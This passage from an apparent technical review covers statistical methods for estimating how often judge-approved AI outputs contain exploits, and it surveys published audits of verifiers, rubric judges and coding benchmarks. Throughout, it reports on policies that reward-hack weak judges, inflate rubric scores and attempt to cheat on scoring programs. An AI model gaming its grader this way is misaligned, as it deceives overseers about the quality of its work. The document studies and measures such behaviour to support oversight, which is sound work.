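Suppose a model auditor reads all 500 answers in the top slice and flags 90, or 18%. Doctors then audit a random 100 of the 500 and find exploits in 22, while the model auditor had flagged 17 of the same 100. The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 18% + (22% − 17%) = 23%. This method doesn't need separate figures for the model auditor's recall and false alarms. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model auditor is, if the doctors' sample is random and their labels are right.

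A bad model can make the estimate noisier than the doctors' labels alone would be. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (model's rate on all outputs − model's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate that uses only the human labels. The data determine λ, which is larger when the model's labels track the human ones closely.

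According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the two sets of labels. A model auditor with 60% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate would have a correlation with the truth of about 0.65 in the developer's top slice and 0.38 below it. It would therefore save about 42% of the doctors' labels in the top slice but only 15% below it. The same auditor is less useful where exploits are rarer, because a larger share of its flags are false.

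Published results show similar variation. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated 500 human labels and 1,000 model labels. When the correlation between human and model labels was 0.9, combining them was as precise as using about 1,100 human labels, but at 0.1 the model labels added almost nothing. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone. A version that first learned where the model tended to agree with people did much better.

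*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ is guaranteed to improve on human labels alone only in large samples, although early work promised that it always would. The guarantee fails in small samples because the method has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. For normally distributed data and n human labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. The usual intervals can also be too narrow. On a protein dataset with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.81. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and the rate on the other, then swapping the halves, fixed the bias but raised the correlation needed for PPI++ to help.

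Martinon and colleagues advise using at least 50 human labels in each stratum, or a bootstrap method if there are fewer. The test they report in detail had a true rate of 55%, so 50 labels would have included about 27 positive cases. Below the developer's cutoff, 50 labels would include about one exploit, so the 50-label minimum is too low for rare exploits.

### Which method to use

Recent papers seem to disagree about which method is better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be when labels are yes or no. The paper also estimates how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The PPI++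 intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide and therefore almost useless.

Two features of that test put Rogan–Gladen at a disadvantage. First, the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the developer's auditors. Second, the human labels came from a random sample of the same comparisons, so they gave a direct estimate of how often people preferred Claude, but Rogan–Gladen uses them only to measure the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both describe likelihood methods that use the labels for both purposes, estimating the true rate and the judge's error rates together.

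Lee and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the set under evaluation. PPI was biased but Rogan–Gladen was not, because Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets.

Planted flaws create this kind of mismatch. The team planted an exploit in a third of the 150 answers in the developer's test set. The auditors flagged 33 of the 150, or 22%, which is 11 points below the true rate. If the team treated this set as a random sample and used PPI, it would add 11 points to both raw rates. The estimates would be 26% for the top slice and 15% for the outputs below it, where the corrected rate was 1.8%. A team that has only planted flaws should therefore use Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is usually better for a team that has trustworthy labels on a random sample of real outputs.

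Sometimes it is best to have people read a random sample and not use the judge at all. Lee and colleagues compared this with spending the same human effort on calibrating a judge for the Rogan–Gladen correction. If recall equals one minus the false-alarm rate, the judge can give a better estimate than human reading only when both are above about 85%, and it does best when the true rate is near 50%. A judge with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate does better than human reading only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Since exploit rates are often below 6%, it is hard for a judge with this correction to estimate them better than human reading does.

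An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand, so a team that checks its interval after every batch and stops once it is narrow enough also needs a different calculation. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid while human labelling continues. In a test on misleading headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. More than half of those headlines were misleading, so the saving may differ when exploits are rare.

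### When the human labels are wrong

PPI corrects a model's labels to match human ones, so it can't correct for exploits that people also miss. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgement as the truth and leave disagreement between people to future work. That may be reasonable when the question is which answer people prefer, but it is much less reasonable in an audit of outputs that a judge has selected for looking good. If the doctors in the PPI example found only 80% of the exploits in their sample, the estimate of 23% should be about 29%.

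Rogan–Gladen with planted flaws avoids part of this problem, because the team knows which answers contain a planted exploit. But it still relies on people to certify the clean answers. If two of the three false alarms were real exploits that the doctors had overlooked when they prepared the set, the false-alarm rate would fall from 3% to about 1%. The top-slice estimate would rise only from 21% to 24%, but the estimate below the cutoff would almost triple, from 1.8% to 5%.

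### When auditors find nothing

If auditors with perfect recall find no confirmed exploit in 100 answers, solving the earlier sample-size formula for the exploit rate gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95%. At 60% recall, the bound is 2.95% / 0.6, or about 4.9%. At 46% recall, the bottom of the recall estimate's interval, the bound is 6.4%. Reducing the bound to 1% at 60% recall would take about 500 answers with no confirmed exploit.

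These figures apply to findings that have survived re-scoring. An audit that raises no flags at all is slightly suspicious, because auditors with a 3% false-alarm rate would raise about three false flags in 100 sound answers, and would raise none only about 5% of the time. If there are no flags, the team should check whether the auditors read these answers as carefully as they read the ones with planted flaws.

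Safety evaluations often report zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. Even with perfect detection, this result would be compatible with a rate of about 0.11%, or roughly one run in 930. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such rates matter because language models have so many users that behaviour nobody saw during development can become common in deployment.

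Best-of-n selection also multiplies small exploit rates. If a policy writes an exploit in one of every 10,000 drafts and the judge always prefers the exploit, about 0.64% of best-of-64 winners will contain one.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Direct sampling would need about 100,000 drafts to find ten exploits at a rate of one in 10,000. Importance sampling can reduce this number. Instead of choosing existing outputs with unequal probabilities, as in the earlier sampling designs, the team generates new ones from a modified copy of the policy that writes exploits more often. It then weights each exploit by how likely the original policy was to write the same text:

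estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P_original(text) / P_copy(text)],

where k is the number of texts sampled and the sum covers only those with an exploit. If 50 of 500 texts contain an exploit and their average weight is 0.001, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. It made the modified copies by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that pushes the model towards harmful answers. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples to match the estimates from direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The paper also showed that a single answer per prompt is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests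 when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors in labelling the samples carry over into its estimate. Angell and colleagues used a model judge to label theirs. For exploits, auditors or re-scoring would have to supply the labels, because the exploits fool the judge being audited. If one in 10,000 outputs in an ordinary sample were an exploit, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce ten false flags for every real exploit.

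*ALE* extrapolates instead, because importance sampling can miss whole kinds of failure. It compares the probabilities a model gives to each next word or word fragment before and after safety training, then reverses and exaggerates the difference to produce an amplified model in which the failure is common. It measures the amplified model's failure rate and how steeply the logarithm of that rate changes with the degree of amplification. It then extends the logarithm in a straight line back to the real model to estimate that model's failure rate.

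With 1,024 labelled samples per amplified model, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts, some of which were below one in 10,000. In one coding task, the estimate from importance sampling was barely 1% of the true rate, while the one from extrapolation was 31% too high. But extrapolation assumes a straight line, and for two other coding targets, one estimate was too low by a factor of eight and the other too high by a factor of five. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B. Training against a judge usually makes exploits more common, so a developer would more likely use such a method to estimate how rare an exploit was before training.

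EleutherAI tested importance sampling as a way to estimate exploit rates. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of cheating in programming tasks and applied the method at several points in training. To make exploits more likely, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words from another copy that had learned to cheat. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The estimates stayed far too low until exploits were common, and some later ones were above 100%.

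The early exploits mostly looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating or anything similar, so prompts that started the model thinking about cheating missed them. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first two checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% from the ten in which none did. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so separating the cases was far easier than predicting the outcome of an ordinary training run.

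## What published audits of judge-approved outputs have found

Published audits have found faults in anywhere from none to more than two-thirds of the outputs a model judge approved, but they measured different things. Some report the share of outputs that were wrong, others report the share of rubric criteria that the judge wrongly credited, and one counts attempts to cheat. None of the audits below removed a suspected trick and had the judge score the output again, so none gives an exploit rate in the sense used so far.

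### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems still listed as open. Aletheia includes a model verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what people found when they graded those answers.

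A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, first graded the answers quickly, accepting that this might mean more mistakes. Specialists then closely examined the 27 remaining candidates and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
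| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The graders marked the other 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Depending on how many of those 12 were sound, between 64.6% and 70.3% of the accepted answers were flawed.

The 68.5% is a fault rate, not an exploit rate, because the verifier may simply have failed to detect ordinary errors. Feng and colleagues did not test whether something in those proofs, such as a confident "clearly" in place of a difficult step, caused the verifier to accept them.

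The 50 answers to the wrong problem are harder to classify. In many of them, the policy seems to have done an easier task than the one set. But Aletheia had not received the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and some problem statements contained mistakes. In one case, it correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem. A team that counts all 50 as faults would report a fault rate of 93.5%.

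Since people graded every accepted answer, the rate has no sampling error, but the grading itself could be wrong. At least 173 of the 200 verdicts seem to rest on the quicker first stage, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often those graders were mistaken. After closer checks, the number of solutions that seemed new fell from nine to five, mostly because of earlier work in the literature. The team also didn't grade the answers that the verifier rejected, so the study can't show how many of those were good proofs.

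### Newer proof systems

Aletheia's run is now a year old, and systems of this kind have improved quickly. In First Proof, a series of tests on research problems with unpublished solutions, expert referees judged six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions correct up to minor revisions, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the next batch, released in October 2026, ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. A system called Siege declined to answer five of the ten and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that thirty experts reviewed these submissions without knowing which system had written them, and that "correct" allowed for small, easily repaired errors. These results are for whole systems, so they don't show how often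 a verifier wrongly accepts a proof.

*QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) describes a system that tries to prove open problems proposed by mathematicians. Its verifier first compares the problem word by word with what the proof claims to prove, then checks every citation, and then checks the argument step by step. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. The mathematicians who had proposed the problems reviewed and accepted all 17.

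If the 17 proofs were independent, the fault rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, even with no errors found. They may well not be independent, because QED solved only five of the 18 research projects it attempted. If they counted as only five independent proofs, the upper limit would be about 45%. That is still well below Aletheia's 68.5%, but the two studies don't show why. QED used a newer model and accepted only 8% of its candidates, while Aletheia's verifier passed answers to 30% of the problems. QED's problems also came directly from people who could clarify what the problems meant.

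*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a less thorough audit. The Bolzano system attempted about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers and flagged 485 answers as promising. The researchers estimate that about 214 of these solve the problem. The other 56% are not necessarily all faulty, because in one of the four collections the estimate counts only answers that the papers' authors confirmed. That collection came from papers accepted to STOC 2026, a computer science conference, and the authors confirmed four of the 41 answers flagged there. For two of those four, they checked only the main idea.

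In the other three collections, the researchers estimate that 210 of 444 flagged answers (47%) are solutions, with estimates for each collection ranging from 36% to 70%. They based these estimates partly on assessments by language models, and say that feedback from many of the papers' authors suggests the numbers are reasonable. A rough guess at the fault rate is therefore 53%, which includes answers that were correct but already known. Nobody systematically reviewed the answers that Bolzano didn't flag.

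The fault rate also depends heavily on how serious a fault must be to count. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) used one model to propose errors in 11 OpenAI preprints and another to check each proposal. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem in its field. The models found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. Yet the main conclusions of all 11 held after revision. The fault rate is therefore 100% if any non-trivial mistake counts, but 0% if only a false main conclusion does.

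### Rubric credits that a stronger panel rejects

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at individual rubric criteria instead of whole outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in each domain. The training judge marked each criterion, as did a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that stood in for human auditors.

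They define the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × R) / Σ (w × N),

where the sums cover every criterion for every question and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 4 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 4. The rate is then 4 / 10, or 40%.

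| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge on medical questions, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A separate test suggests that the rising rates reflected a real loss of quality. GPT-4.1 graded both policies' answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until around step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain.

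The 65% rate is a share of newly credited criteria, not of answers, and new credits are likely to include a disproportionate number of mistakes. If the judge's verdict on a borderline criterion changes back and forth between checkpoints, the criterion counts as new each time the judge credits it again. A criterion that the judge always credits never counts. Part of the initial 39% could therefore be noise, so the rise to 65% is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge than either figure alone.

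### Why unanimous rejection gives a lower bound

If the panel is right whenever all three members reject a credit, every case in the numerator is a real mistake by the training judge. The numerator leaves out real mistakes that at least one panel member also makes, so the true rate is at least as high as the reported rate. For example, if 50 of 100 equally weighted new credits are undeserved and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of those, the reported rate is 39% and the true rate is 50%.

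The bound fails if the panel also rejects credits the answer deserved. If all three members wrongly rejected 15 of the other 50, the reported rate would be 54%. Models often share errors, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Some studies don't resolve split verdicts. *RMA* (2026), for example, had at least three mathematicians grade each proof and recorded the result as inconclusive unless all of them agreed.

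Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as pass or fail on answers from older GPT-4 models. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fail labels with a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100. The weak training judge scored 76 on medical criteria and 75 on science criteria.

But the strong training judge also scored 80 in both domains, level with the individual panel members. When it disagrees with the panel, the experts might agree with either. The 15–28% range could therefore include many credits that the strong judge was right to give, so it is safer to call it a rate of disagreement. The difference between the weak and strong judges is better supported, since the strong judge also does better against the experts' labels.

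### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations for each of the 53,447 rejected credits and describe the mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions, which fell into three groups. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a maximum number of doses a day, and the answer gives only the dose |
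| The judge credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against ibuprofen, and the answer merely recommends paracetamol |
| The answer is on the right topic but makes a different point | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a dose based on weight, and the answer gives one based on age |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mistakes fell into the groups in similar proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. They may look more uniform than they were because the same two models described and sorted every case. The groups are still a useful checklist for auditors. Criteria that join two requirements with "and" deserve particular attention, since the judge overlooked one of the requirements in about a third of all cases.

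### When the rubric is the problem

The study's other comparison, between judges with and without a rubric, can detect faults that the rubric ignores, which the exploitation rate can't. After the policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three panel models preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

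On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The rubrics help explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the total weight, while those that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. A policy trained on such rubrics raises its score by adding material and loses little when some of it is wrong.

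The size of the disagreement depends partly on the instructions. The judges without a rubric were prompted to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No doctor made the same comparison. On HealthBench, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding problems, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower.

### The overclaim fraction

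*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) reports a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini. The stronger judge was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much and was used in place of human auditors.

In one study, Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions and tested on a difficult part of HealthBench. Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge both rose at first, but the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, the overclaim fraction averaged 40.4% on medical questions and 37.3% on science questions.

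The proposed remedy is to leave a random subset of criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. Leaving out about half lowered the overclaim fraction to 37.2% on medical questions and 29.5% on science. It also raised the average score given by the stronger judge by 2 and 7 points, respectively. Nearly all these results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

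A single stronger judge has its own biases. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. This is a good argument against a constant bias, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a judge that becomes harsher as the policy's style changes. The outputs offer some independent support for the stronger judge's falling scores, because late in training every science answer ran to the length limit, and many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

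### OWE-Bench's search for cheating

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Programs rather than a model judge score the results, by running, measuring or simulating them, but the paper's audit is relevant because it had two stages. Language models read all 2,912 runs by 14 AI models, and people then checked each counted finding against the commands, the task's instructions and the scoring program.

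The final count, published in November 2026, was 38 runs with an attempted exploit, or 1.3%. A run counted only if its commands showed the model pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Failed attempts and attempts the model later reversed also counted. The researchers left out 11 borderline cases, which would have raised the rate to 1.7%. They describe ten runs that reused example designs as the least clear-cut of the 38. Excluding those ten lowers the rate to 1.0%.

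Only eight of the 38 attempts at cheating earned any score, and three of those did no better than the task's baseline. That leaves at most five runs, or 0.17%, in which cheating could have improved the result. For two of the five, the researchers don't know how much the violation contributed.

People checked the flagged runs and removed false alarms, but they didn't read a sample of the runs that the models had cleared, so 1.3% is a minimum under the audit's own definition. If the models found 60% of the attempts, the true rate would be about 2.2%. Cole and colleagues accept that a model may have made attempts even if the audit found none.

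### Unsupported claims

Published rates for unsupported claims in judge-approved research reports are scarce. An and colleagues observed that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had some defect, but they gave no figure. Some of the cited theorems and web addresses didn't exist, and some sources didn't contain the result attributed to them. These proofs had not yet passed a separate citation check.

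Mahmoud and colleagues report that the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with the strong judge. When they compared answers to the same question, the ones that met more of the criteria rewarding the inclusion of something had more claims (r = 0.44) and more false claims (r = 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was about the same (r = −0.01).

An audit of research reports should give both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim, because the second rate rises with the number of claims per answer even when the policy is no less accurate per claim. If 2% of claims are false, independently of one another, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 55 claims has a 67% chance.

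### Which rates can be compared

| Audit | What it checked | Who gave the final verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 200 accepted answers | Mathematicians | 68.5% flawed |
| An and colleagues | 17 accepted proofs | Mathematicians who proposed the problems | None flawed |
| Zámečník and colleagues | 444 flagged answers, excluding STOC | Researchers, partly guided by models | About 53% not solutions |
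| Mahmoud and colleagues | New rubric credits | Panel of three models | 15–75% rejected by all three |
| Yang and colleagues | All rubric criteria, without dropout | One model | 37–40% wrongly credited |
| Cole and colleagues | 2,912 runs | People, for cases that models found | 1.3% with an attempted exploit |

Only the first three audits focused on outputs that a judge had selected. Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. checked answers to every test question, regardless of score. Mistakenly awarded credit would probably be more common among the top-scored answers alone, since it raises the score.

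None of the six audits planted flaws to measure what share the auditors would catch. The panel's comparison with human experts is the nearest substitute, but it tests whether models can grade an output against a given criterion, not whether they can find an unexpected fault. Some audits had no human check at all. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), for example, pairs of models audited proofs that a verifier had certified. One model's audit was missing 48 verdicts, and counting those as rejections would overstate how often it rejected proofs.

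Audits also rarely check what the judge rejected. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did, though its verifier is an ordinary program. One author reviewed 101 accepted and 76 rejected answers and disagreed with two verdicts in each group, for error rates of 2.0% among acceptances and 2.6% among rejections. The Erdős study lacks an error rate for rejections.

A very high figure can also measure how accurate an audit's flags are rather than how often outputs are defective. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a numerical check flagged 41 formal translations of mathematical statements. A dataset had labelled all 41 translations correct, but experts found a real defect in each. This result doesn't show what share of all the translations labelled correct were defective, because the experts reviewed only the flagged ones.

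Comparisons are safest within a study, such as between the weak and strong judges or between training with and without dropout. The 65% and the 40% from the two rubric studies have different denominators, even though both studies used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge on similar medical questions. At step 600 in Yang and colleagues' run without dropout, the training judge credited 87.7% of all medical criteria, and the stronger judge rejected credits for 41.5% of all criteria, or 47% of the credited ones. The 47% still isn't the same measure as the 65%, which covers only new credits and requires three models to reject them.

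## Comparing exploit rates between models and over time

A developer who audits each new version of a policy can't tell from the number of confirmed exploits whether exploits are becoming rarer, because that number also falls when exploits become harder to spot.

Suppose 10% of one model's top-scored answers contain an exploit and auditors find 80% of them. The audit then confirms exploits in 8% of the answers. A stronger model has exploits in 15% of its top-scored answers, but auditors find only 40% of those, so its audit confirms 6%. The stronger model appears to have the lower exploit rate, although its true rate is 1.5 times as high. Dividing both results by the 80% recall measured on the weaker model gives 10% and 7.5%, which still ranks the models in the wrong order. To rank them correctly, the team needs to measure recall separately for each model.

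### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The best evidence that recall can fall this far comes from judges rather than auditors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 2,347 mathematics problems and then check one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

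Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which could have made the comparison unfair, so Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once. In a separate analysis, difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company, so shared weaknesses may explain part of this drop. But the pattern held for nearly all 15 verifiers and in two other subject areas.

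This is probably because weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. An auditor who looks for contradictions would probably lose recall in the same way, but one who redoes the calculation might not.

Fixed tests have a similar weakness. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first reported a strong correlation between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate on two programming benchmarks. In October 2026, Iyengar examined 17 models on one of those benchmarks and found that the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar concluded that developers must re-measure a verifier whenever they change the model that writes the outputs.

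A stronger model's accepted programs can be wrong less often even if its wrong programs are more likely to pass. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

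All these results compare different models on fixed sets of outputs. It is less certain whether the same thing happens to one policy during training. Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key, but they cite firmer evidence for rewards that a policy generates itself. In one run that rewarded agreement with the policy's own majority answer, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

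### Verifiers that hold up

Part of the apparent decline comes from applying an old cutoff to new outputs. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models on answers from two Llama models. With the same cutoff for both, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the stronger model than from the weaker one. When Iyengar set a separate cutoff for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine reward models still passed more wrong answers from the stronger model, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the stronger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong.

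Some verifiers also remain reliable when policies are trained against them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several verifiers with an exact measure of the true reward. One ended up giving near-perfect scores while the true reward lagged behind, but a policy trained on a judge did as well as one trained on the exact measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of incomplete programming tests in which wrongly accepted programs did not become a bigger problem over 800 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also found no upward trend in exploitation of the strong rubric judge they tested.

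A weak judge may stay accurate for longer if it also sees criticism of the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the policy trained without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. When the same policy also learned to criticize each answer, and the judge read the criticism before deciding, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with an answer key.

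In early experiments without a word limit, however, the critic's criticisms grew long and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also made the critic leave out explanations that might have helped the judge. The study is good evidence that a judge's decline is avoidable, but it covers one pair of models and a subject with clear right answers.

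### When a better policy makes a checker look worse

A checker's measured performance can also fall because the mix of faults has changed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied a policy that had to solve school mathematics problems and put each answer in a box. One part of the verifier checked only for the box. The paper measured that part's AUC, the chance that it scored a randomly chosen successful answer above a randomly chosen failure.

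Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%, and the box checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than a coin toss. Yet it still recognized missing boxes almost perfectly. There were simply few left to find, and most of the remaining failures were wrong answers in neat boxes. The measured AUC is

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_other,

where q is the share of failures that do have a box. A_own is the checker's AUC on failures without a box, and A_other is its AUC on the rest. A perfect box checker has an A_own of 1 and an A_other of 0.5, since it can only guess about wrong answers in boxes. As q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, even a perfect checker's AUC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

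If a developer responds to that fall by retraining the checker on the new policy's outputs, the checker might get worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with small classifiers that predicted whether software for analysing heart signals would fit a device's limits. Retraining on whether each design succeeded overall cut the classifiers' AUC on the original policy's outputs from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. Even with the correct labels, AUC fell to 0.77 in one of four settings, because the new outputs contained too few designs that broke the limits. Adding failures from the original policy kept AUC at 1.00 in all four settings.

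An audit team should likewise keep planting old kinds of exploit after they become rare, and report recall for each kind, so that it can distinguish auditors getting worse at finding exploits from a change in the kinds of exploit they are looking for.

### How to make a fair comparison

The models should answer the same prompts with the same settings and number of drafts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that solutions that passed an automatic check but failed a manual one were more common on harder benchmarks, so a model audited on easy prompts would look better than it is. On the hard AIME problems, general models also produced such solutions more often than specialized mathematical models did, so skill at a task doesn't always make errors harder to detect.

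The team should report exploit rates at both a fixed score cutoff and a fixed percentile cutoff. In this invented example, the developer has trained a new policy, and the same judge has scored 10,000 answers from each of the old and new policies.

| Answers audited | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring above 9.0 | 105 exploits in 500 (21%) | 240 exploits in 2,000 (12%) |
| Top 500 | 105 exploits in 500 (21%) | 110 exploits in 500 (22%) |

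Among answers above the fixed score of 9.0, the exploit rate has almost halved, but the number of exploits has more than doubled. Among the top 500 answers, almost nothing has changed. The upper row is relevant to a developer who keeps every answer above 9.0, and the lower row to one who always trains on the top 500. If the judge has also changed, the team should use one version of it to score both sets of answers.

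Each model needs its own planted flaws, because a flaw written in the old model's style could stand out in the new model's answers. The team can have each model write flaws into its own answers, then check the flaws as in any other test of recall.

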